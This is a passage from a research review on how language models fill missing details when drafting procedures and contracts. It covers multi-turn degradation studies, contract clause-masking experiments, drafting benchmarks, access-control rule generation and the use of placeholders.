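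One argument against relying on a model's defaults is that they change. After a model update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Yang and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in July 2026, describe underspecified prompts as twice as likely to regress when the model or the prompt changes. An update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Developers who had never asked for skimmable text, because the model always wrote it, would have had no warning.

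Still, 5.9% is a fairly small share, and a procedure that the clinic drafts once doesn't change when the model does. An update in June doesn't make a correct guess about the deputy from March wrong. The instability matters more to a hospital group that has a model write forty procedures, or redraft them every year. Half of them might tell staff to escalate after 30 minutes and the other half after an hour, though nobody chose either limit.

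A model's guesses can vary between attempts even when the model hasn't been updated. *AM-Bench* ran each combination of task, model and harness three times with the same setup. With complete requests, 85.0% of the combinations succeeded at least once and 67.0% succeeded every time. With an ambiguous goal, 39.7% succeeded at least once but only 10.8% succeeded every time. A manager who tries a drafting tool once and likes the result therefore learns little about what it will do next time.

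### When the details arrive later

Users often supply missing details only after the model has responded. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

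Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in stages than when they received it all at once. When the researchers gave them the same pieces as a list in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of the performance they had with the whole instruction, so they could use all the information when it arrived together.

Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best attempts were only about 16% worse, but the difference between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on it even after new details contradicted it.

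This weakens the argument that a model can safely guess because the user can always correct it. When the user repeated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when given the whole instruction at the start. So if the clinic manager has corrected a draft several times, she may do better to start a new conversation with all the details in one request.

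In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.2, but disagree with the earlier explanation. They think guessing early is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. They also point out that the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so the model may take the user's next message as a sign that everything so far is fine.

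That criticism is fair when a real user would notice the mistake, as the manager would notice the wrong deputy. But she would probably let a guess like the 30-minute limit pass, so a simulated user who stays silent is fairly realistic in that case.

Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models can't solve the problem because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That is true only in the early turns, when a model can only guess, wait or ask. By the last turn the user has supplied everything, so a better model could drop its early guess and start again. Their solution is similar. A second model rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant answers, and this recovers much of the lost performance.

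### Helpful users and automatic checks

The simulated users in these studies answer immediately and know the answer to every question that matters, but the clinic manager may take a day to reply, or give the number of a deputy who has left. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. So the tests probably make asking look more useful than it would be in a clinic.

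Models did worse even though Laban and colleagues guaranteed that every test conversation would end with enough information to solve the task. The researchers expect performance to drop further in real conversations, which lack that guarantee.

The scores also leave out the user's time. *LHAW* measures the gain per question but not the burden of being interrupted. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 reached 91% by asking questions in 81% of its attempts, while Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% and asked in 11%. Which model is preferable depends on how much the extra questions burden the user.

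Mistakes also show up faster in coding than in drafting. An agent that guesses wrong can run the program, see an error and try something else before it hands over the work. In the *AMBIG-SWE* experiment, Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing information by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. An agent drafting a refrigerator procedure can't run it to check a guess. If it names the wrong deputy, the sentence is still grammatical, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a nurse phones. Success rates for guessing in code therefore probably overstate how well guessing works for written rules.

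Automatic checks can also be too strict. In one *AM-Bench* run, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a report that passed every check on its content, but the run failed because the model had skipped a required step. A person might have been happy with the report. Similarly, a manager who hasn't chosen a deputy might accept any of three senior nurses, but in a test built from a finished procedure, only the nurse named in the procedure would count as correct.

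The checks are even stricter about blanks. An agent that left the header cells white and added a note asking which colour to use would fail the spreadsheet task, as would one that made them pink.

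## Predicting missing contract terms from the rest of the contract

Contracts are more like procedures than code is, because they are largely rules for events that haven't happened yet. They also provide the strongest evidence so far that a model can correctly guess a missing term. In *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), Arbel and Hoffman hid clauses in real contracts and tested how well people and models could predict them from the remaining text.

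### A commission for a cancelled concert

One contract was between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G, who was about to tour Europe. He would get $40,000 plus travel expenses for a show, and the agency would collect the money from the local promoter and earn a commission.

Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause that entitled the agency to its commission even if the show didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the reason. They changed the names, marked where the clause had been, and invented a dispute that the clause would settle. In the dispute, the artist slips and falls shortly before the concert and has to cancel, and the question is whether the agency still gets its commission.

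Readers chose from four answers, in random order:

- No, because without a show there is no fee to take a commission from.
- No, because a medical emergency cancels all duties to pay.
- Yes, in full, because the agency successfully arranged the deal.
- Yes, but only in part, such as half.

The third answer is correct. A follow-up question, also with four options, was about when the agency would lose its commission. The correct answer was that this would happen only after serious misconduct or extreme carelessness.

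The rest of the contract contained strong hints. A section on accidents included the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission", though it didn't give the amount or mention gross negligence. Even so, only 32.2% of the lay readers answered the first question correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The leading models were right more than 90% of the time.

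### How people and models did

In the second contract, an injured worker hired a law firm and a day later accepted a $60,000 settlement without consulting the firm. The hidden clause gave the firm its full percentage fee anyway. In the third, a drinks company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer bill for stock it had made in response to a forecast.

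The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. Six models each did 20 runs, without web access or other tools. Averaged over the three contracts, lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, law students slightly more often, lawyers 59% and models 88%. The differences between the groups of people weren't statistically significant. The models' accuracy ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

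The follow-up questions were harder. About 26% of people got both questions right, compared with 54% for the models and 6.25% for random guessing. A model can therefore predict the gist of a clause and still get its limits wrong, which matters if the missing item is a time limit or an exception.

In the bottle contract, for example, the models correctly predicted in 84 of their 120 runs that the manufacturer could bill for the bottles, but they got the price wrong in all 84. In 81 of those runs, the model chose the price listed in the first section of the contract, but the hidden clause allowed either the current price or the cost of materials plus storage. People did much better on this question.

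Lawyers did worse than lay readers on the first bottle question. Most who got it wrong thought the company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract.

### How much came from the contract itself

A model might predict missing terms well because most contracts of a given type are alike, even if it learns little from the specific contract. To separate these two sources of success, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test with only the contract's title and the questions. The models still answered 68% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so they beat chance by 43 percentage points, compared with 63 in the original test. This fits the paper's estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one third from the specific text.

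Results varied widely around that average. Removing the contract didn't reduce accuracy at all for the law firm and the bottles, but accuracy fell almost to chance for the concert, because the agency's deal was apparently unusual. So the two-thirds figure shouldn't be treated as a constant. The contract's text may add anything from nothing to nearly everything to a guess, depending on how unusual the deal is.

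In another check, the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side but kept the questions the same. Accuracy dropped to 60%. They take this as evidence that the models were using the text, but call them "excessively obstinate" because their predictions shifted less than they should have.

Arbel and Hoffman also worried that models might just be good at multiple-choice tests, so they collected 145 recently filed agreements and replaced the four options with a yes-or-no question about who should win. On disputes that the other models mostly got wrong without the contract, showing a model the contract raised its accuracy from 26% to 49%. They count this as evidence that the text helps, but it is weaker than it looks because random guessing would score about 50%. The contract may have given the models evidence against their first expectation without showing them the right answer.

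The models also tried to write the missing provision themselves, and GPT-5.6 graded the results. The models succeeded 53% of the time from a description of the dispute alone and 61% when they also had the contract. The 61% can't be compared directly with the 88% from the main experiment, which used different contracts. But it is probably the better guide to drafting, where a model isn't given four options that include the right answer.

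### Ordinary and unusual terms

Three contracts are too few to support a general claim, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the multiple-choice test on 119 commercial contracts from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The same six models chose the right answer 87% of the time overall, with individual scores from 84% to 92%. They did best on standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and credit agreements (95%), and worse on employment agreements (76%) and clauses about who pays for whose losses (61%).

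A model sorted the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal default. The six models recovered 93.6% of the clauses that did and 59.8% of those that didn't. These rates and the overall score imply that 97 clauses were usual and 22 were unusual, and that the unusual ones led to 53 of the 90 wrong answers. The researchers treat the sorting as only suggestive, because experts might disagree about what is usual.

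A rate of 59.8% is still impressive. A model that always predicted the usual term would get nearly all the unusual clauses wrong, so the models must have picked up something from the surrounding text. But all six models got the hidden clause wrong in the same five contracts, and each of those clauses reversed a usual default. One let a licence holder transfer its rights to anyone without permission.

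A weakness of the test is that another model wrote the scenarios and answer options. Models may find it easier than people do to reject wrong answers that a model wrote. Removing the panel model most closely related to the one that wrote the questions lowered the score only from 87.4% to 86.6%, but this doesn't show that the questions would be as easy if lawyers had written them.

### Had the models seen the contracts before?

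A model trained on the complete contract could reproduce the clause from memory instead of predicting it. The researchers took the first three contracts from PACER, a paid database of US court filings that is hard to copy in bulk. They found only the bottle contract in the free archives they checked, and the models did worst on that one.

Of the 119 newer contracts, 112 were filed after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025. On those 112, the two models scored 91.1% and 88.4%, the same as their overall rates, so memory of the contracts themselves can't explain the results.

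The models had certainly seen many similar contracts, since lawyers reuse old templates. This is a fair advantage because a drafting model would have it too, but it suggests that the results will carry over less well to documents with fewer public examples. For example, a small clinic's rule about who approves the disposal of vaccines may not resemble anything a model has read.

### What a drafting model could learn from this

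Suppose a model filling gaps in the clinic's refrigerator procedure guessed as well as these models did. There is no evidence that it would, but the two accuracy rates show how much depends on whether the clinic is typical. With the invented costs from the earlier example, in minutes of the clinic's time, the four responses compare like this:

| Response | Usual term (93.6% right) | Unusual term (59.8% right) |
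|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 4.5 | 28.4 |
| Stated assumption | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Placeholder | 5 | 5 |
| Clarifying question | 6 | 6 |

If the clinic does what most clinics do, a silent default is slightly better than a blank, and a stated assumption is better than both. If the clinic has its own arrangement, the silent default is by far the worst option. The model usually can't tell which case applies, because the missing item is what would show that the clinic is unusual.

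The table probably understates the problem for unusual clinics. It assumes the manager is equally likely to catch a wrong guess in both columns, but a wrong guess about an unusual arrangement tends to look normal, which makes it harder to catch. If this clinic's deputy is the receptionist, "call the senior nurse on duty" is wrong but still reads like a sensible procedure.

A drafting tool could have several models fill each gap separately and flag the gaps where they disagree. In the 119 contracts, all six models chose the same answer 89 times, and they were right in 87 of those cases. This method would have missed the two cases where all six confidently agreed on the wrong answer. Arbel and Hoffman found that the models tended to make the same mistakes, and they warn that a panel of models doesn't amount to independent verification.

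### One hole in a finished document

The experiment was easier than drafting in several ways. First, readers knew where the gap was and what kind of question the missing clause would settle. A drafting model has to detect on its own that the manager named no deputy, and models often miss such gaps.

The readers also had the entire contract. Its price, cancellation terms and division of risk were negotiated together, so each clause carried some information about the others. Arbel and Hoffman compare this to a radio signal that a listener can reconstruct when part of it is lost. They acknowledge that a clause someone wrote and then removed may leave traces, such as the sentence about cancellation in the concert contract, that a clause nobody wrote would be less likely to leave. The clinic manager's request is a few lines long and has much less redundancy.

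A model can't fix this by writing the rest of the procedure first and then inferring the deputy from it, because that text would reflect the model's own expectations about clinics and add no evidence about this one. Arbel and Hoffman raise a similar problem with contracts written by AI agents, whose clauses may no longer be evidence of what any person wanted. They suggest that the instructions given to the agent might become the main evidence instead. For the refrigerator procedure, the model would have to go back to the manager's short request.

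If the clinic already has a full handbook, the situation is closer to the experiment. A model that finds the same nurse named as deputy in the fire, flood and power-cut procedures has good reason to suggest her, though the clinic may have chosen someone else for vaccines.

Written procedures may also be harder to complete than contracts. *What am I missing here?* (2025) removed random sentences from stories, recipes and Wikipedia articles, and tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could restore them. The models did poorly on the more loosely structured texts. This is only weak evidence that contracts are unusually easy to complete, because the models are now old and restoring a sentence is a stricter task than choosing its meaning from a list.

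The most important difference is that every hidden clause had a correct answer, because the parties had agreed to the clause and signed it. The results are therefore much less relevant to a decision nobody has made, such as who may approve disposal. The same is true of other tests that remove a known detail.

### The dispute over machine interpretation

The masking experiment was partly a reply to critics. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two scholars, argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. One of its examples was a contract with New York City that left its duration unclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 both rejected the city's claim that it could end the contract at any time. This broadly matched the court's reading, but nobody could check either answer against what the parties had wanted.

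*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that small changes in the setup of such methods can reverse the answer, and that even a perfectly stable answer may not reflect what the parties meant.

Grimmelmann and colleagues tested reliability with one of the earlier paper's examples, a marriage agreement in which millions of dollars depended on the date of the divorce filing. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing, and filed again years later. One OpenAI model had favoured the second date by more than 100 to 1. A later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When they made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of about 91%, whichever date was listed there.

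The legal scholar Brandon Waldon and colleagues, whom Grimmelmann and colleagues quote, reported that models' judgements about meaning are "highly sensitive to subtle prompting variations" and that a user can exploit this to get a preferred answer. Another scholar, Jonathan Choi, tested models on five contested legal questions, each worded 2,000 ways, and concluded that off-the-shelf models' judgements are unreliable.

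Arbel and Hoffman respond that people are inconsistent too. They reanalysed Choi's data and found that the typical person was about as far from the average human answer as the models were. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of Choi's questions and at most 9% for a third, but in roughly 30% to 50% for the other two. They also randomised the order of the answers in their three-contract experiment, so a model that always chose option A would have scored about 25%.

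This answers the complaint about reliability fairly well, at least for newer models on ordinary contracts. Agreement between models is a weaker defence, because two models can agree for a bad reason. Grimmelmann and colleagues had already shown this when they found that Claude 3 Sonnet shared GPT-3.5's preference for option A. The five contracts that all six newer models got wrong also suggest that agreement is not a reliable sign of correctness.

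The second problem is harder. Grimmelmann and colleagues wrote that no experiment could show whether a model's reading is correct, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The newer paper's main advance is to provide one by hiding a clause from a signed contract, but this works only for terms that somebody wrote down. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Hiding a clause guarantees that there is one correct answer, but not that the model can supply it.

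Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that each way of querying a model needs its own validation. By that standard, a good score on multiple-choice questions doesn't establish that a model can write the missing clause unaided, and the 61% result suggests they are right to require separate validation. They mainly criticize judges' use of models, though, and can imagine models helping to draft contracts reliably under proper supervision.

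The two sides' discussion of what parties could do before a dispute is the most relevant to the drafting problem. Arbel and Hoffman propose that a contract name the model whose predictions will count as evidence about the contract's gaps. Both parties could then run the draft through that model before signing and write their own term wherever they disliked the prediction. Grimmelmann and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the idea, object that the parties would have to agree on so many details of the setup that they might as well settle the likely disputes themselves. In the clinic example, one message to the manager would settle the question of the deputy.

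## Drafting rules and procedures from incomplete instructions

Arbel and Hoffman had models predict one hidden clause, but a clinic manager who asks for a refrigerator procedure needs a whole document. Only a few studies have had models write documents like this, and most scored how complete the result was rather than checking where its details came from.

### Asking first and writing afterwards

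Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, had a model ask for missing information before writing a document. They made up three scenarios: a letter to a landlord about a problem in an apartment, a contract for the sale of goods, and an employment agreement based on a fixed template. Each scenario had five short texts with known flaws, mostly missing facts, and instructions listing what the document needed. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o compared each text with the instructions and wrote questions. The researchers answered them, and the model produced a corrected document.

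In one text, a seller wrote only that she was selling a car to Reed Thomas, who would pick it up on 20 December 2024. The model asked which car she was selling, at what price, whether she would be liable for defects, and what her name was. It used her answers to write a five-part contract in which Jane Smith sells a 1999 Volkswagen for $475, "as-is".

The instructions also called for the date of the sale, which the seller hadn't given. The model silently defaulted to the pickup date instead of asking. This was fairly harmless, although Thomas could have bought the car a week earlier.

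| Scenario | Questions covered every gap | Document followed the instructions | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to landlord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sale contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Employment agreement | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The perfect scores in the last column depend on a narrow definition of invention. Lauritsen and Westermann counted something as invented only if it was an entirely new fact, so reusing the pickup date didn't count. In another case, the tenant had written that a leak ruined a computer, and the model added to the letter that the computer was essential for the tenant's personal and professional activities. That didn't count either, though a landlord might well dispute it.

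The employment agreements scored low mainly because the model changed wording that was supposed to stay fixed, rather than because information was missing. The template had five slots to fill, such as the employee's name and job title. The model also asked about other details, such as the start date, and often changed the fixed text as a result. In one agreement, it also mishandled an optional section. Asking unnecessary questions can therefore damage a document as well as waste the user's time. If a model asked the clinic manager what temperature range she preferred, her answer might replace the correct 2°C to 8°C.

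GPT-4o's questions covered every gap in 14 of the 15 texts, which is much better than most models did in the tests of noticing missing information. However, five texts per scenario are too few to give reliable rates, and GPT-4o is now an old model. It probably did well because the instructions listed what each document needed, so it only had to compare two texts. A clinic could probably get some of the same benefit by giving the model a list of what every emergency procedure must include, such as a deputy and a time limit.

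Later drafting studies use newer models and many more documents, but they don't let the model ask questions.

### Clauses that sound finished

For *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, fast models write about 8,900 contract clauses of 22 types, including insurance, confidentiality and jurisdiction. The contracts were between two businesses, a business and a consumer, or a business and a government. Each prompt targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail.

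Three models then scored the clauses using LENS-CRAFT, a rubric with nine dimensions, such as legal soundness, completeness and the allocation of risk. Each score runs from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in court). The worst of the nine scores becomes the clause's overall risk level:

R = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

If the scores were averaged, a well-written clause with one fatal defect could still get a good score. Using the worst score prevents this, but it also makes the overall results look worse. If each of the nine scores had an independent 10% chance of being 3 or worse, 61% of clauses would end up at level 3 or worse. Narayanan and Singh found 59%. This means that a lawyer would want to revise most of the clauses, but it doesn't show that most of what the models wrote was faulty. Only 24% of clauses were ready to use, ranging from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite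 to 43% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

Many of the weak clauses used general wording where they needed a specific term. One, by Qwen 3.5 Flash, stated that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", without naming a court, a governing law or any escalation steps. Insurance clauses lacked a minimum amount of cover, and security clauses promised "industry-standard security measures" without explaining what to do after a breach. The instruction to "contact the appropriate person" in the refrigerator procedure has the same fault.

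Other clauses lacked exceptions. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but made no exception for fraud or breaches of confidentiality. A lawyer would normally consider these exceptions without being asked, so they are close to retrievable details, and it is fair to blame the model for leaving them out.

A model is less to blame for not knowing where the parties want to settle their disputes. Narayanan and Singh criticise clauses that assume a court or legal system that may not apply, especially in consumer contracts, where local law can override the choice. They also criticise a clause that puts the agreement under "applicable law", because it doesn't identify which law that is. So a model that hasn't been given the jurisdiction can lose marks for guessing or for being vague.

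A placeholder such as "[governing law: parties to confirm]" would avoid both faults, but the study has no separate results for placeholders. The models were also instructed to return only the text of the clause, which left no room for questions or notes about assumptions.

The scores come mostly from AI models, and people checked only about a tenth of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both a judge and one of the models tested, but it still had the highest share of high-risk clauses, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own work.

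### How a checklist scores a blank

In *W-RAG*, Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026) tested longer documents, including company policies. They wrote 100 briefs, each describing an organisation's situation and the sections a document needed. GPT-4.1 then drafted the documents using passages from about 2,000 public sources, such as company filings, regulations, scientific articles and news.

The researchers mainly wanted to improve how the system chooses those passages. A standard search takes the best matches from all the sources together, so one type of source can crowd out the others. Their method matches passages to topics in the brief and gives each type of source its own share of the space. The average checklist score for policies was 67% with this method, up from about 30% with a standard search. For healthcare policies, the score rose from 25% to 55%. Better access to sources helps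 a model write a more complete policy.

But a model can also earn points on the checklist by making things up. The sample checklist for policies is worth 25 points, including 3 for assigning roles and responsibilities and 2 for risk controls and escalation paths. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives full points for an item that the draft clearly satisfies and half points for one that is "mentioned but incomplete or underspecified". It is told to focus on whether the required content is present, but is not told to check whether the organisation supplied that content.

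By these rules, a placeholder for the clinic's deputy would probably get half points, while an invented deputy would get full points. A policy with marked blanks for its governance structure, roles, escalation path and review date, worth 9 points altogether, would then score 4.5 points less than a policy that made up all four, or 18% of the total. Dhulipala and colleagues had people verify the judge's scores, but these reviewers could only answer yes or no for each item, and "no" included anything "insufficiently covered", so they might have given the placeholder no points.

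The briefs contain gaps of this kind. The sample brief, for a financial company's policy on generative AI, requires escalation paths and "incident thresholds" but supplies neither. Public sources can show what other companies do but not what this company has decided, so a model has to copy another company's thresholds or invent its own to get full points for them.

Dhulipala and colleagues also measure how much of each draft comes from its sources. They compare each sentence with the most similar source passage and label the sentence "synthesized" if the two aren't similar enough. A drafting tool could highlight those sentences for the user to check. However, this method would probably miss many invented numbers, because "call the director within 30 minutes" would closely match a source that allowed an hour.

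*Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating scoring rubrics, also treats missing thresholds, timelines, named entities and escalation guidance as defects when the question calls for such details. This makes sense when the details are public, as with how to store vaccines. But when the missing detail is the name of a clinic's deputy, a rubric like this could encourage a model to guess unless it also gave credit for a marked blank.

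Sometimes an assessor has good reason to mark down an unfinished procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 50% for escalation procedures, partly because the company had promised to develop procedures for incidents instead of describing ones it already had. The assessors wanted to know how well the company had prepared, and the promise didn't show that. But if a model drafting a clinic's procedure invents a deputy to fill a gap in its instructions, the procedure looks more finished while the clinic is no better prepared.

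A workplace example supports the distinction between facts a model can find and facts it must get from people. Dhulipala and colleagues describe about 15 employees who used a tool related to W-RAG to draft bids for government contracts. The employees reported saving 12 to 18 hours per team each week. The tool was especially useful for sections that reused the company's existing material, such as its past performance. People still had to do much of the work on staffing plans, which changed too often for the tool to handle reliably. A clinic's list of who covers for whom has the same problem.

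### Turning written rules into code

Computer systems that control access to files need precise rules, so researchers who translate written rules into code have had to decide how to handle gaps. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that uses a model to split each rule into parts. "Nurses may read prescriptions", for example, has a subject (nurses), an action (read) and a resource (prescriptions). If any of these is missing, the tool stops and reports the problem to an administrator.

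The tool also checks the parts against a schema, which is the organisation's list of valid roles, actions and resources. If a model produced a "deputy vaccine officer" role that the clinic didn't have, this check would catch it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy cite earlier research warning that models may infer attributes that don't exist.

In a follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), they also put the schema into the prompt that generates the code, to stop the model from using an undeclared field, such as a user's department, even if the written rule implies one. This system produced correct code for 50.3% of 372 written rules. A single prompt to the same Claude model produced correct code for 15.3% and usually returned no code.

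Neither method invented any fields in the 77 rules that both turned into code, but the single prompt left out some conditions. It kept the ownership condition in only 2 of 5 rules with phrases such as "their own records", and the status condition in 5 of 9 rules with words such as "pending". Without the ownership condition, a rule that lets patients see their own records could let them see everyone's. The full system kept all 14 conditions because it searched the written rule for such phrases and sent the code back to the model if the matching condition was missing.

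These samples are tiny, and the problem was a failure to use conditions already in the written rules, not a gap in the instructions. The failure does show that checking a draft only for invented details isn't enough, because a model could correctly leave the deputy's name blank but still omit a restriction that the manager had stated.

Stopping whenever something seems to be missing can mean rejecting complete instructions. The system rejected 166 of the 372 rules (45%) because it couldn't clearly identify a subject, an action and a resource, though all 372 had them according to the dataset's annotations. Few users would keep using a drafting tool that rejected usable requests that often.

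A schema also can't detect when the model chooses the wrong item from the list. If "senior nurse" and "receptionist" are both valid roles, the schema will accept either as the deputy. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested a similar weakness with 120 rules that were well formed but too broad. For example, a rule might give access to a whole patient record when the original sentence allowed access only to the patient's medical identifier. Structural checks caught 11 of the 120 rules.

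Their solution is to turn each coded rule back into an English sentence and ask a model whether the original text states it. Together with a few simpler checks, this "back-translation" flagged 10.5% of 714 sentences for a person to review, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. About one in three flagged sentences had an error, so the extra review seems reasonable for rules about medical records.

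Something similar could work for a refrigerator procedure. A second model could check whether each instruction in the draft appears in the manager's request or a named source. CDC's guidance would support the temperature range, but nothing would support the 30-minute limit, so the model could mark it as an assumption. Because the manager's request is so short, this check would probably flag far more than 10.5% of the sentences, so the model would need to avoid flagging immaterial details.

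Unlike most procedures, access control has a safe response when a rule is missing, because the system can refuse any action that no rule allows. Habib and colleagues recommend keeping conditional permissions out of software that can't check the conditions, so that access stays closed until another program has checked them. The clinic can similarly keep the labelled vaccines until somebody with authority approves throwing them out. There is no equivalent for the missing deputy, because calling nobody isn't safe.

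### Blanks in templates and specifications

According to Lauritsen and Westermann, software that helps lawyers fill in blanks in documents has been available since the 1980s, and one free American service, LawHelp Interactive, has delivered over a million sets of documents in each of the last several years. An expert identifies the gaps in advance by deciding which parts of a form can change, and the program asks the user about those parts.

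Some templates for building specifications print a suggested value in brackets next to an empty pair of brackets, and the user keeps one and deletes the other. This combines a stated assumption with a placeholder, and it could work well for the clinic's time limit:

> If there is no answer within [30] [__] minutes, call the medical director.

A suggested value in brackets gives the manager a starting point and shows that she still has to choose. This wouldn't work for the deputy's phone number, since there is no sensible number to suggest.

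Engineers often write "TBD", short for "to be determined", when a requirement isn't settled. Under the current edition of the main international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (IEEE, *Systems and software engineering*, 2018), a set of requirements isn't complete while it contains TBDs, but engineers may take some time to resolve them, depending on the risks. An older standard that it replaced, IEEE 830, gave more detailed advice, saying that the writer should explain why the answer isn't known, what has to happen to settle it, who is responsible, and by when.

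Without that information, a TBD can be hard to interpret. In OMG's *TEX 1.0 FTF*, a list of problems with a draft technical specification, a reviewer from the company Thales asks what TBD means in an entry about "the data needed for displaying the 2525C symbol set (TBD)". It could mean that the data hadn't been chosen yet, or that it had been chosen but not written down.

Following the older standard, a placeholder for the disposal decision might look like this:

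> Approval of disposal: [TO BE DECIDED. The request did not say who may approve it. Clinic manager to settle this, or pass it to whoever has the authority, by (date). Until then, label exposed vaccines and keep them in correct storage.]

A model can write the reason and the next step from the request alone. It doesn't know who has authority over disposal or when they could decide, so if it wrote "medical director to decide by 1 March", it would be putting two unflagged guesses in the placeholder. Making the manager responsible for finding the right person is safer, because she asked for the document.

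The last sentence of the placeholder goes beyond the engineering advice by adding a temporary rule for staff to follow. But four placeholders like this could take up half of a one-page procedure, so a drafting tool might keep the reasons and deadlines in a list for the manager and leave only a short blank and the temporary rule in the text.

### AI-written clinical documents and emergency plans

Models have written some clinical documents well, mainly when the missing details were in public sources or in material they already had. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote surgical consent forms that were more complete and accurate than those surgeons wrote. These forms cover an operation's risks and benefits, which are largely public knowledge. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* reports that GPT-4o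 improved summaries of surgical trials on all 14 reporting items, including harms and trial registration. GPT-4o had each trial's text and strict instructions to use only that text.

Plans that depend on professional judgement are harder to draft. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity* compared exercise programmes for people recovering from orthopaedic problems. Experts' programmes got better ratings than those written by AI alone or by novices using AI, particularly for safety and for how the exercises progressed. AI did improve the structure of the novices' programmes. This matches the contract clauses, where the models were better at form than at substance. But a low safety rating could mean either that a programme left out a limit, such as when a patient should stop, or that it included a bad one.

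Research on clinical notes does separate omissions from additions. One study covered in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI documentation systems, found an average of 23.6 errors per case in notes written by ChatGPT-4. Omissions made up 86% of the errors and additions 10.5%. The model is old, and clinical notes record events rather than give instructions. Like the missing conditions in the access rules, these figures suggest that losing details is a serious problem in its own right, but they don't show what a model does when it was never given the details.

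Invented numbers are also hard to score. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how-to instructions by comparing them with a reference and looking for critical failures. In one example, a recipe for red lentil dhal made with an oven and a skillet, the two failures are soaking the lentils for 30 minutes instead of 8 hours and not using the oven. Leaving out the oven is clearly a mistake because the request mentioned one, but the request gave no soaking time, and another cook might reasonably choose a shorter one. A test that compared one clinic's 30-minute limit with another's one-hour limit would have the same weakness.

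*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a way to reduce invented steps in plans for responding to cyberattacks. The model suggests several actions, and the system picks the one least likely to be made up. This could filter out a step that makes no sense for the system under attack. It wouldn't help much if the plan needed the name of the engineer on call and nobody had supplied it, because any name the model suggested would be a guess.

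People leave gaps in emergency plans too. *Mass casualty incident preparedness and response* examined a Lebanese government hospital's 2016 plan for handling large numbers of casualties. The plan named the responsible team and explained how to activate the response, but it lacked specific alert levels and escalation thresholds and had no procedure for evacuating the emergency room. The hospital's staff could have found out or decided these things much more easily than a model could. So an AI-written plan that lacks an escalation threshold may be no worse than the plan a hospital would otherwise have had.

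*The Art of Writing and Implementing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for Laboratories* recommends involving the people who will use a procedure in writing it, and testing it before distribution. For the clinic, this could mean asking a nurse to follow the refrigerator procedure while pretending that the manager is away. She would immediately notice if the deputy's line were empty. If it contained an invented deputy, she might find that the person doesn't know about the role, but only if she made the call.

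None of these studies compares placeholders directly with silent defaults and clarifying questions, and there seems to be no other study that does so for drafted procedures. Lauritsen and Westermann come closest, but they tested only questions. There also seems to be no good estimate of how often people put a document into use with its placeholders still empty. In the clinic calculation, the choice between a placeholder and a stated assumption depended on that rate. Lawyers and engineers have used marked blanks for decades, which is good reason to think they are practical, but a busy clinic manager may still leave them empty.

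## How deployed assistants and their users handle gaps

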